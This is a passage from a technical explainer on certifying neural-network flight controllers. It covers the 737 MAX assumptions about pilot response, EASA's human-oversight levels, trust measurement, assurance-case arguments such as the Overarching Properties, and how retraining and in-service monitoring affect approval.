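| The same, from 50 feet | Under 6 seconds | Under 3 seconds, probably too few to climb away |

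A pilot can't back up a learned inner loop but can back up a learned planner for most of a flight. Close to the ground, even the planner needs an automatic safeguard.

### What Boeing assumed about 737 MAX pilots

When engineers grade the severity of a failure condition for certification, they may assume that the crew will respond correctly, which can lower the grade. That assumption proved wrong in two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in October 2018 and March 2019, which involved hand-written software and killed 346 people.

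That software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down when the measured angle of attack was high. According to a review by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement, act immediately to relieve the forces on the controls, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. Boeing classified unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as a "major" hazard.

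Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it didn't simulate the faults that might cause the movement. On both accident flights, a false angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS. The same reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had to deal with several problems at once, not just the stabiliser movement that the pilots had faced in the simulator.

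The NTSB compared three crews who met this failure:

- On the Lion Air flight before the first accident, the crew noticed the automatic movements after several of them, switched off the electric trim and finished the flight with manual trim.
- On the next Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but not fully in the last few cases.
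- On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the captain's first trim correction came about 12 seconds after the stabiliser began to move. The crew then apparently switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still out of trim and they had to keep pulling. Shortly before the crash, the recorded data suggest that the trim was on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

The grade mattered because a major condition is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. If a failure is graded major rather than catastrophic only because the crew is expected to deal with it, crews can mishandle it no more than about once in 10,000 times. If they mishandled it one time in ten, there could be a catastrophe every million hours, 1,000 times the limit.

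To show in a simulator, with 95% confidence, that crews fail less than once in 10,000 times, the maker would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is too many to run. A more realistic 29 trials without a failure would show, with the same confidence, only that at least 90% of crews respond correctly.

The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and that the FAA develop better ways to check assumptions about pilots. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association followed up with a report, GAMA (2023), whose main topics include pilot response time and how to choose representative pilots for tests. The cargo aircraft's maker should simulate the failure of an airspeed probe with all its consequences, because simulating only the elevator movement would repeat Boeing's mistake.

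### Experiments with one pilot at the controls

Some of the best recent evidence on takeovers comes from an EASA-commissioned study of flying airliners with smaller crews. Manufacturers had proposed that one pilot fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time during cruise while the other sleeps. Pilots may already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover.

*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines earlier research, interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. One experiment used an Airbus A320 simulator to study fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The other used an A350 simulator to study normal operations and failures.

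In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls. Several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one, but the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a pilot would handle a fire immediately after waking. Crews also found it hard to work as a team again after the interruption.

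In the A350 experiment, a complex system failure could give the lone pilot a high workload, though this varied a lot between crews. Participants considered a working autopilot essential to complete the recovery alone. During a medical emergency, one pilot chose an unsuitable diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. Pilots who ended the rest period early, because they expected the emergency to get worse, had a lower workload than those who waited.

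Rutten and colleagues also collected response times from earlier work. An airliner cruising at 480 knots would cover these distances in the meantime:

| What the crew has to do or recover from | Time | Distance flown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put on oxygen masks after a sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet | 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness | 2 to 4 nautical miles |
| Notice that the other pilot is subtly incapacitated | 30 seconds to 4 minutes, 90 seconds on average | 12 nautical miles on average |
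| Recover from sleep inertia | Up to 35 minutes | Up to 280 nautical miles |

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that this arrangement is as safe as flying with two pilots. The main gaps were in detecting incapacitation, checking the lone pilot's decisions and dealing with sleep inertia. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends single-pilot operation of large airliners.

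The experiments had few participants and didn't involve a learned controller. The manufacturers hadn't shared details of their planned cockpit systems with the researchers, so the conclusion applies to current cockpits and could change. But the results give reason to doubt that a bored pilot could step in successfully when a network fails after hours of uneventful flight.

### The person's role at each EASA level

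In its 2024 guidance, EASA sets out what authority the person keeps at each AI level. The last column adds what the maker would probably have to show for the role to be useful:

| Level | Person's authority | What the maker would have to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1A and 1B | Full: the person decides what to do with the system's information or advice | The person can judge the advice before acting on it |
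| 2A | Full: the person can check every decision and intervene in every action | There is time to check and intervene |
| 2B | Partial: the system takes some decisions, and the person can still intervene in every action | The person knows what the system has decided |
| 3A | Limited: the person can override selected decisions after an alert | The alert comes early enough |
| 3B | None | The aircraft can cope alone |

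EASA tells applicants to classify the person's high-level tasks and to avoid splitting the system into small functions that nobody is supposed to supervise. This supports the maker's argument that the remote pilot only needs to oversee the flight path. But EASA also tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt, and a lower level wouldn't give the pilot more time.

In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It asks for a workable role that includes training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery, and suggests that authorities ask whether the role is realistic in abnormal operations. By that test, calling the remote pilot a supervisor of the pitch network would not by itself strengthen the safety case.

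*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily check whether human oversight is effective, which the EU AI Act requires it to be. Part of this requirement is that people stay aware of automation bias, their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. An inspector can confirm that an override button works, but would need an experiment to find out whether people press it when they should.

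### Alerts, overrides and training

In its 2024 guidance, EASA asks designers to monitor whether the network's inputs are within the ODD, whether its outputs are within expected limits and how confident the system is in those outputs. If each monitor has its own alert, one iced airspeed probe could set off three alerts, plus the one that the backup has taken over. The NTSB recommends design standards for systems that make clear which action comes first. On the cargo aircraft, the remote pilot could get one message that airspeed is invalid, the backup is flying and the aircraft needs to leave the icing.

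At the rates assumed for the run-time monitor, false alarms come every 56 hours and genuine unsafe commands every 1,000 hours, so about 18 of every 19 alerts are false. This is tolerable for the pitch network because the backup acts without waiting for the pilot. If the pilot had to judge each alert on the path planner, with the same ratio of false alarms, the pilot would learn to ignore the alerts, including the real ones.

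The MAX accidents also show how an override can fail. Pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, but it could activate again five seconds later if the measured angle of attack was still high. The cutout switches stopped it until they were turned back on, but left the Ethiopian crew with an aircraft that was hard to hold level. An override for the path planner should therefore stay on until the pilot cancels it. Testers should trigger it in the worst state in which a pilot might need it and check that the pilot can control the aircraft afterwards.

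A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would see a genuine unsafe command about once every 17 months, too rarely to stay in practice. Simulator training should therefore include failures with several misleading alerts, and cases where the network is right and the pilot should not intervene. The A350 results also suggest that crews should practise asking for help early.

### Measuring trust

Researchers call a pilot's trust in a system calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in the current situation. A pilot who over-trusts the system relies on it where it is unreliable, and one who under-trusts it rejects good help. DARPA's ACE programme tried to measure both pilots' trust and the performance of its air combat agents.

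In an approach described in National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) slides, the autonomy flies the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot works on other tasks and can take over at any time. Researchers infer the pilot's trust from whether they take over, and from heart rate, skin response and eye movements. *Automating Flight Control* reports that University of Iowa researchers measured pilots' responses in an L-29, a two-seat jet trainer, in which a safety pilot carried out the AI's commands. According to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human*, SoarTech modelled pilots' trust from such data and planned to compare that trust with the dogfighting algorithms' abilities.

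That comparison is essential, because measuring trust doesn't establish whether it is justified. The measurements are also hard to interpret. A dogfight raises a pilot's heart rate whether a person or the AI is flying, and a relaxed pilot in the L-29 may have trusted the safety pilot more than the AI. A pilot who takes over may distrust the AI, or may have correctly judged that it was making a mistake.

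In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which ACE partly funded, Smith and Schnell tested a system for calibrating pilots' attention. With the system, pilots performed their tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower cognitive workload. The better performance is the most useful result, because higher trust would be harmful if the agent were unreliable.

Another way to measure trust is to ask people directly. Hartzler, a researcher at the training company CAE USA, describes an experiment in which operators reported their trust in real time. When they reported high trust, they more often behaved in ways that indicated trust. Researchers can use these reports to check what heart rate and eye movements are measuring.

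The NDIA slides cite a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which people calibrated their trust in a system better when they saw continually updated information about its confidence than when they saw information about its overall reliability. Such updates would suit a path planner, which may be 99.9% reliable overall but much less so in an unusual storm. But a network's confidence can be high even when its output is wrong, so the display should also show how close the aircraft is to the edge of the ODD.

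### Explanations for pilots, engineers and investigators

The pilot has the least time for an explanation. EASA suggests judging explanations for users by whether they are understandable, relevant, timely, valid and at the right level of detail. No explanation of a single elevator command could be timely. An explanation from the path planner, such as "turning left, storm 12 miles ahead", takes a second to read, and the pilot can compare it with the weather radar. But if the planner and the explanation rely on the same faulty data, the explanation will make a bad turn look sensible.

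An engineer can study a flight for weeks. Recording the pitch network's six inputs and its output as 32-bit numbers, 50 times a second, produces about 5 MB of data an hour. Because the network is frozen, the engineer can run the recorded inputs through it again and get the same commands, provided the replay uses the same arithmetic.

The engineer can also change one input at a time. Suppose the aircraft's nose dropped when the airspeed reading was 40 knots too high, and the network's formula at that moment reduced the elevator command by 0.05 degrees per knot. If no hidden unit switched on or off over those 40 knots, the false reading reduced the command by 2 degrees. EASA asks for enough data to detect departures from expected behaviour, reconstruct the sequence of events and follow trends over many flights.

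Accident investigators need the same data after a crash, so EASA expects airborne systems to have a crashworthy memory that keeps its contents without power. It also wants records of how the person and the system interacted, which may include voice recordings and images of the workstation. For the cargo aircraft, half of this evidence is at the ground station. The maker would need to synchronise the station's clock with the aircraft's, because an error of even one second could make the pilot appear to have acted before the alert.

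An online-learning controller would be harder to investigate. If it had as many parameters as the pitch network and changed all of them with every command, a complete record would take about 3.4 GB an hour instead of 5 MB.

A perfect replay can show that a false airspeed reading caused the wrong command, but not why training produced a network that depended so heavily on airspeed. To find out why, investigators would need the training data or simulator, the reward formula and the records of earlier versions, all of which the maker should keep.

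### Remote pilots and fleets

Link delay can make a remote pilot's corrections harmful. Suppose the aircraft pitches up and down once every two seconds, and the pilot's corrections reach it one second late. That is half a cycle, so a command to lower the nose arrives when the nose is already falling and strengthens the oscillation. A remote pilot should therefore send commands such as a new heading or altitude and leave the faster corrections to the aircraft.

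The aircraft needs a plan that the crew approved before take-off in case the link fails completely, such as circling for five minutes and then flying to a chosen airfield. If the link failed for one minute in every 100 hours, the aircraft would be without a pilot for 1/6,000 of the time. If the path planner also made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, a mistake would coincide with a link failure about once in 6 million hours.

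This calculation assumes that the two events are independent, but a thunderstorm could disrupt the link while giving the planner a difficult choice. If one dangerous mistake in ten came during a lost link, the two would coincide once in 10,000 hours. The maker therefore has to show that the planner and its automatic safeguards are acceptable in bad weather without the pilot's help.

The maker may also want one person to supervise several aircraft. EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), which amends guidance for drone operations, lists "multiple simultaneous operations" among its abbreviations. EASA's example of Level 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert.

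Suppose each aircraft raises two alerts an hour, at random, and each takes the operator two minutes. Standard queueing theory then gives the average wait before the operator can start on a new alert:

| Aircraft per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7% | 4 seconds |
| 5 | 33% | 30 seconds |
| 10 | 67% | 2 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 14 minutes |

With ten aircraft, an alert would wait two minutes on average, which is all the time the aircraft in the earlier example had before it reached the ridge, even though the operator would be free for a third of the hour. Alerts may also come together. If a storm affected all ten aircraft at once, the last would wait 18 minutes. The limit on aircraft per operator should therefore depend on the worst cluster of alerts the operation might produce, not on the average workload.

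### Responsibility when the system has authority

A Level 3 system has authority to act but can't be held responsible for the result. EASA suggests that authorities ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. According to mefby.vercel.app, both proposed forms of Level 3 oversight, by a remote person or by a separate system, are meant to satisfy the AI Act's requirement for human oversight. Oversight by a separate system would be hard to defend as human oversight unless people could still stop the operation or change its limits.

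In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions, who gives AI the authority* (2026), Eding Yi argues that a person may be formally responsible without having the time, information or means to control the outcome. Yi would hold the designer, manufacturer, operator and regulator accountable as well as the supervisor. For the cargo aircraft, this would make the maker answerable for an unstable pitch loop, since the remote pilot could not have prevented the accident. The pilot could be answerable for ignoring a clear alert about the ridge, unless the operator had assigned the pilot too many aircraft for anyone to respond.

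### Whether people should intervene more or less

Pilots' organisations want people to keep more control. The European Cockpit Association, quoted by Halldale, says humans "must remain the sole decision-making authority". The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) argues that automation can add safety to a two-pilot cockpit but cannot make up for a missing pilot. Some evidence supports them. The crew on the first Lion Air flight stopped a failure that the designers hadn't properly anticipated, and the returning pilot in the A350 simulator helped correct a bad diversion.

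There is also a good case for less human intervention. Auto GCAS saved an unconscious pilot who could not have approved its recovery. Rutten and colleagues assume that an airliner with one pilot at the controls would start an emergency descent automatically after losing cabin pressure, because the crew might have only 15 seconds of useful consciousness. According to the World Economic Forum article, requiring a person to approve every AI decision could create safety risks.

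Pilot intervention can also make a good system less safe. Suppose the path planner makes 1,000 decisions, one of them dangerous, and the pilot catches 90% of dangerous decisions. If the pilot also overrules 2% of the good decisions, and one in ten of the replacements is dangerous, the pilot removes 0.9 dangerous decisions on average but adds about two. Under these assumptions, the pilot improves safety only if they overrule fewer than about 0.9% of the good decisions.

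Much of the disagreement arises because people are considering different decisions. A person is most useful when there are minutes to spare and independent information, such as weather radar or an air traffic controller's warning, to compare with the planner's choice. Neither is available in the pitch loop, so the maker should claim no credit for the remote pilot there. For the planner, it could claim credit based on response times from simulator trials in which pilots have been watching uneventful flights for hours and don't know that a failure is coming.

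## Making the safety argument and keeping it valid after changes

The maker of the cargo aircraft now has requirements, training records, test results, proofs, flight recordings and simulator trials with remote pilots. An authority needs to see how these show that the aircraft is safe, and where the reasoning might fail. Engineers usually set this out in an assurance case. *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (Safety Critical Systems Club, 2022) defines an assurance case as a claim about some property, such as that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, together with the arguments and evidence that support it.

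Developers of hand-written software can mostly rely on meeting DO-178C's objectives, but the maker of the pitch network has to explain why its substitutes for some of those objectives are good enough.

### The Overarching Properties

One proposed structure for such an argument came out of a workshop that the FAA sponsored in December 2015. The participants wanted to reduce aviation's many assurance objectives to a few general ones. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, describes the three properties they arrived at. The last column gives examples of how the pitch controller could lack each one:

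| Property | Definition | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | The written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what the stakeholders need | No requirement covers a sudden 15-degree change in the requested pitch |
| Correctness | The product does what that description requires, in all foreseeable operating conditions | The angle of attack reaches 11 degrees in still air, when the requirement allows 10 |
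| Innocuity | Any part of the product that the description doesn't require has no unacceptable impact | The network has also learned to move the elevator back and forth 25 times a second |

The stakeholders' needs include whatever the safety assessment and the regulations demand. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment.

A product needs all three properties, but the applicant can choose how to demonstrate them. The working group first tried to write criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but turned to explicit arguments after case studies in 2018 revealed deficiencies in those criteria. Holloway intends the properties as an optional alternative to documents such as DO-178C. He admits that nobody has conclusively shown that the three are sufficient. Since 2016, the group has challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three but doesn't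 deserve approval, and by 2019 nobody had.

### A level A runway system

The most demanding public attempt to apply the properties to a neural network is a July 2026 report that the FAA sponsored. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway centreline after touchdown and could serve as a backup if the pilots were incapacitated. Engineers at GE Aerospace and GE Vernova did the research, and the report opens with a notice that it isn't FAA policy.

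The system has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing. Each camera feeds a separate perception subsystem, in which a filter rejects unusual images and a neural network uses the rest to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its angle to the runway. The networks only produce these estimates. Conventional software does the steering, with a flight management system that combines the three pairs of estimates and sends steering commands to the autopilot.

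Paul and colleagues consider two versions of the autopilot, one that a person can override (EASA's Level 2) and one that no one can override (Level 3B). They assume level A for both, because a failure of either could be catastrophic.

They used public networks and data from earlier research. The images came from a flight simulator, in which a camera on the right wing of a Cessna Caravan filmed one runway in four kinds of light. The earlier researchers shrank each image to 8 by 16 grey pixels so that a verification tool could handle the network. The network has 128 inputs, hidden layers of 16, 8 and 8 units, and two outputs. It has about 2,300 parameters, half as many as the pitch network.

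The next table gives the networks' errors on test images. Each score combines the squared errors of the two outputs, so lower is better.

| Trained on | Afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four (179,327 images) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

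Paul and colleagues chose the network trained on all four conditions. It did better at night than the network trained only on night images, but its error score at night is still about five times its daytime score. The scores are hard to interpret because they mix metres with degrees. If each score is the sum of the two squared errors and nearly all of the night error is in the sideways distance, the typical error at night is about 4 metres. An average also doesn't show the worst case, which matters most at level A.

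### From hazards to requirements

The safety assessment starts with the whole system and works down to the network:

| Level | Failure condition | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole system | Steering is lost or incorrect | Catastrophic |
| Perception subsystems | All three stop providing data, or their combined data is dangerously misleading | Catastrophic |
| Network | Ordinary noise or distortion, missing from the training data, causes a wrong output | Can contribute to misleading data |
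| Network | The inputs change over time, for example after a sensor update, and the filter rejects them | Can contribute to lost data |

Paul and colleagues say the list isn't exhaustive. They also count a wrong answer for a normal image that is new to the network as a failure condition. A machine-learning engineer might call this error acceptable because no network is always right, but the aircraft could still leave the runway.

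They then wrote four example requirements:

1. The perception subsystem computes the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline during approach and landing.
2. The network does the same whenever it receives a filtered image.
3. The training data includes every known, non-adversarial variation in the inputs that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions.
4. The flight management system announces a failure when all three subsystems disagree for 10 consecutive cycles.

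An authority would probably return these for revision. None specifies how accurate the angle has to be, so a network that was always 30 degrees wrong would arguably comply. The first two also leave out the sideways distance, although the flight management system uses it. Paul and colleagues present the third as a notional example and don't assess its quality.

The fourth requirement doesn't specify how long a cycle lasts. At one cycle per second, the rate at which the researchers collected images, an aircraft rolling at 60 knots would travel about 310 metres before the announcement. At 50 cycles per second, it would travel about 6 metres. In the version without a person, something also has to act on the announcement.

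Comparing the three subsystems also doesn't help when they agree on a wrong answer. If all three use the same network, glare on a wet runway could mislead them in the same way. The training images came only from the right wing, so the network wasn't trained on views from the nose and left-wing cameras.

### The three arguments

For each property, Paul and colleagues give a general argument that engineers would adapt to their own system. Each argument is a claim followed by premises, and every premise needs its own evidence.

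The Intent argument requires correct, complete and verifiable requirements. It also covers the training data, because the data largely replaces low-level requirements. The data must suit the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no malicious or incorrect examples. The aircraft may use the network only within the scope that the stakeholders agreed on.

For Correctness, the developers have to show that they trained the network properly and that it meets its requirements. They test it after training and again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. The test data has to represent the operating conditions, and the people who develop the network must not see it.

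Innocuity is the hardest of the three to argue for a neural network. Nobody can separate a network into required and unrequired parts, as reviewers can with hand-written code, so Paul and colleagues argue indirectly:

1. The safety assessment identifies every way in which the component could contribute to an unacceptable impact.
2. For each one, a requirement on the component or on the equipment that receives its output mitigates the effect.
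3. Therefore no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact, whichever part it is.

This reasoning is valid, but the first step is a very strong claim. Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that it is hard to prove that anyone has found all the failure conditions of such a system in the real world. The second step also depends on Correctness, because a requirement on the network mitigates nothing unless the network meets it.

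The maker of the pitch controller can simplify the first step by listing effects instead of causes. The network affects the aircraft only through the elevator command, so every failure is some sequence of commands between −20 and 20 degrees. If the level A monitor and backup can handle any such sequence, the maker doesn't need to know which combination of weights might produce it. The perception system has no equally simple safeguard, because the flight management system can't locate the centreline without the cameras.

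### What the arguments depend on

All three arguments cover only the network and its filter. Paul and colleagues assume that existing standards, or separate arguments based on the same properties, will cover everything else, including the flight management system and the software that prepares the images. That software has to treat images identically in training, testing and flight. The Innocuity argument depends only on the existence of a requirement on the flight management system, and someone else has to verify that the system meets it.

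The report doesn't include evidence that the example system satisfies the premises. It also lists questions that still need research:

- how to define an unusual input well enough to design the filter
- how to calculate a network's failure probability, as engineers do for a conventional sensor
- how to test efficiently whether data represents complex operating conditions
- how to detect a network's failures reliably in operation
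- whether the arguments can include some explanation of how the network works

For a level A system, the lack of a failure probability is probably the most important gap. Without one, engineers can't connect the error scores in the table to the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The arguments also cover only supervised learning, so they would need to be modified for a pitch network trained by reinforcement learning.

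### AMLAS and the SCSC objectives

The University of York's AMLAS method gives developers a sequence of stages to follow, whereas the Overarching Properties describe only what must be true of the finished product. A developer could reasonably use AMLAS to produce the evidence and the Overarching Properties to organise the final argument.

The Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC) instead lists objectives at three levels: the computation, the architecture around it, and the whole platform, such as an aircraft. One objective is that the system tolerates operational inputs inconsistent with its training inputs. Another is that someone has defined acceptably safe behaviour for the platform. The list includes a comparison with AMLAS and would be useful for checking the pitch controller's argument for gaps. Several projects have applied the objectives, but in 2022 the SCSC did not yet consider them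 "proven through use".

### Whether a tidy argument can hide weak evidence

Critics of assurance cases worry that a well-organised argument can make poor evidence look convincing. For example, a developer could claim that the runway system's training data suits its operating conditions, and support this premise with a report on 179,327 images in four kinds of light. But every image shows the same simulated runway, which a reviewer would miss if they only checked that each premise had a document attached.

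Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* proposes a stricter test, in which reviewers look for defeaters (new facts that would change their minds) and accept the argument only when none remains unanswered. An obvious defeater here is that the aircraft will land on other runways. The developer could answer it by collecting more images or restricting the system to one runway.

Independent reviewers also help, because the people who wrote an argument are badly placed to find its flaws. DO-178C already requires independence for some of its objectives. Rushby (2017) counts 33 of the 71 objectives at level A and 5 of the 26 at level D.

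Another response is to state how confident the assessor is in each premise. If an argument needs ten independent premises and the assessor is 95% confident in each, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. To reach 95% overall, the assessor would need to be about 99.5% confident in each. A long chain of fairly good evidence can therefore be weak. However, the inputs to this calculation are opinions, and the premises are rarely independent. *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments (2025)* proposes a way to include defeaters in such calculations.

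Some evidence suggests that arguments expose weaknesses as well as hide them. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, reviews a case study of a neural network that monitors an aircraft battery. The engineers could not fully demonstrate Intent or Correctness because their data wasn't representative enough. Daw and Holloway see this as a success for the method, and writing the argument at least did not lead to automatic approval in this case.

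The alternative, a checklist of objectives, also has less support than it may seem. Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether existing standards for safety-critical software work, despite aviation's good record. According to *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (Varchev, Staudacher and colleagues, 2025), it is also hard to establish agreed best practice for machine learning, particularly when developers can't test learned systems in flight before certification. An explicit argument therefore seems better than a checklist for the pitch controller, but the authority will need reviewers trained to challenge it, and their review will take longer than checking off objectives.

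### Why retraining has no clear boundary

An assurance case applies to one version of a product. When engineers change hand-written flight software, they trace which requirements, code and tests the change could affect, and redo only the work on those. If a programmer lowers the limit on elevator movement from 1.2 degrees per command to 0.8, the trace records might identify a dozen tests to rerun.

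Retraining the pitch network has no such boundary, because it can change every parameter. Even if the maker retrains only the output layer, with its 64 weights and one bias, the change can affect the aircraft anywhere in the ODD. The bias is part of every elevator command, and each weight affects the command whenever its unit is on.

The maker can sometimes instead show that the change has only a small effect on the elevator. A verifier might prove that the new network's elevator command never differs from the old one's by more than 0.3 degrees. If the proof that the aircraft stays below 10 degrees angle of attack already allowed for an elevator disturbance of 0.3 degrees, it also covers the new network. This works for small corrections on an unchanged aircraft. If the commands differ by more, the maker has to produce new evidence.

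Aviation authorities generally class a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and as major otherwise. The maker would struggle to show that retraining an inner-loop controller is a minor change without first repeating much of the assurance work. Holloway's account of the Overarching Properties doesn't cover continued airworthiness, but he expects developers would have to show later that a product still has the three properties.

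### Retraining after an actuator change

Suppose the supplier stops making the cargo aircraft's elevator actuator, and the replacement moves at up to 40 degrees per second instead of 60. The aircraft maker should first test the existing network with the new actuator in the simulator. If the network still meets every requirement, the maker can keep it without retraining. Assume it fails because in strong gusts it commands faster movement than the actuator can deliver, and the aircraft begins to oscillate.

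The change also affects the conventional software. Successive commands may now differ by only 0.8 degrees, so the rate limiter needs a new value. The run-time monitor assumed a delay of 0.1 seconds for detecting a problem, switching and moving the elevator. If 0.05 seconds of that was for moving the elevator by 3 degrees, the slower actuator needs 0.075 seconds and the total rises to 0.125. The aircraft is then recoverable if

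α + 0.125q + q²/40 ≤ 16

where α is the angle of attack and q is the pitch rate. At 20 degrees per second, the monitor now has to switch at 3.5 degrees instead of 4. If the maker forgot to update the formula, the aircraft could reach 16.5 degrees, past the stall limit. The same formula appears in the ODD, so the ODD changes too, and so do the requirements for the training data that the maker derived from it.

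| Evidence | What the maker can reuse | What it has to repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety assessment and requirements | The hazards and most requirements, after a review | The recoverable set and every requirement that depends on the actuator |
| Simulator | The aerodynamics and sensor models, if still valid | The actuator model, checked against measurements of the new part |
| Training | The reward or the old control law, if it still suits the slower actuator | The training itself, with a record of every candidate network |
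| Tests | The procedures, pass marks and search tools | All results for the network, with new random flights |
| Proofs | The tools and the properties to prove | Every proof about the new parameters or the new actuator |
| Flight code | The three lines of arithmetic and the execution time | The comparison of parameters, the rounding bound and tests on the aircraft's computer |
| Monitor and backup | The parts that the change can't affect | Level A verification of the new limits, and recovery tests with the slower actuator |
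| Flight tests | The test methods and safety limits | Enough flights to check the new predictions |

The simulated hours in the test plan take only minutes to run, so the maker gains little by arguing that some of those tests are unnecessary. The results also replace the old estimate of how often the network issues unsafe commands.

The flights and the level A work cost much more. The first flight programme had 180 test points in 18 flights, and the maker might propose to repeat 60 of them in six. The 60 would include points at every speed and at the rear centre of gravity. If the angle of attack at any point was more than 1 degree above the predicted value, the team would stop to explain the result and then fly all 180. The maker should agree this plan with the authority before retraining, because afterwards it could choose points where it knows the new network performs well.

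Version numbers are a simple but important safeguard. Without them, a reader may not notice that a test report in the assurance case came from the old network and no longer supports the premise it was cited for.

### Watching the aircraft in service

A frozen network doesn't change in service, but its operating conditions do. Actuators wear, mechanics replace sensors, and operators start flying to new airfields. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests asking applicants how, after deployment, they will detect and manage drifting data, declining performance, cyber threats, misuse and unexpected behaviour.

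Some of this has to happen during the flight. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a DLR project that uses one formal model of the ODD both to generate test scenarios and to monitor the system in operation. This keeps the tests and the monitor consistent, but any condition the engineers leave out of the model will be missing from both. The pitch controller's ODD also limits gusts to 10 knots, but this limit is checked only against a weather forecast, so the aircraft can leave its ODD without anyone noticing. After each flight, the maker should estimate the gusts from the accelerometer recordings and check how often they exceeded the limit.

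Rejecting unfamiliar inputs can be dangerous. In the runway system, each filter blocks images that differ too much from the training data. If an operator replaced all three cameras with a newer model, all three filters might reject every image, and the aircraft would lose its steering data during landing. Changing a sensor can therefore require almost as much analysis as changing the network.

Slow drift may be visible only in data from the whole fleet. If a controller issued one unsafe command per 1,000 flight hours, an aircraft flying 1,000 hours a year would have about one a year. A fleet of about 50 aircraft would fly some 4,000 hours a month and have about four unsafe commands in that time. The monitor would also raise about 71 false alarms a month, so engineers would have to use the recordings to tell the unsafe commands from the false alarms.

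The maker could investigate whenever the monthly count of real cases reached 10. If the true rate stayed the same, chance alone would trigger an investigation in fewer than 1% of months. If the rate doubled, each month would have about a 28% chance of triggering one, so the maker would notice after three or four months on average. That delay is tolerable only because the monitor and backup handle the unsafe commands in the meantime. The maker should also watch for signs that the backup is getting weaker, such as recoveries that take longer than predicted.

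Regulators did not write the existing incident-reporting rules for these cases. In the United States, the holder of a design approval must report certain failures, including flight control failures that interfere with normal control of the aircraft, to the FAA within 24 hours of establishing that they occurred. European rules allow 72 hours. An unsafe command that the backup corrected smoothly might not have to be reported, although it is evidence about the network. The maker could agree with the authority to report every case in which the aircraft came within a degree of its limit, and any month in which the count reached 10.

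Each report should include the network's version and its recorded inputs. Retraining the network to fix a reported flaw could take months, but the maker can narrow the ODD for the whole fleet much sooner. For example, if the flaw appeared only below 110 knots, operators could raise the minimum speed for using the network from 100 to 110 knots while the maker worked on a new version.

### Controllers that keep learning

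An online-learning controller is much harder than a frozen one to fit into an assurance case. If it issued 50 commands a second and updated its parameters with each one, it would produce 180,000 versions in an hour of flight. Evidence of Correctness would apply to the version that the maker tested, which the first update in flight would replace.

Holloway also lists the constraint that the applicant provide the data needed to reproduce the approved design consistently, which such a controller would struggle to meet. Two aircraft that left the factory with identical controllers would have different ones after their first flights, so a problem on one might not exist on the other. Engineers might also have to freeze the weights to calculate stability margins, as on NASA's NF-15B.

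Run-time assurance helps because the monitor doesn't depend on how the controller works. But the earlier calculation assumed one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, and a controller that keeps learning might get worse without warning. If the maker can't limit that rate, it has to assume the backup will take over on every flight. With one-hour flights and a backup that fails once in a million demands, there would be a catastrophe every million hours, 1,000 times the permitted rate.

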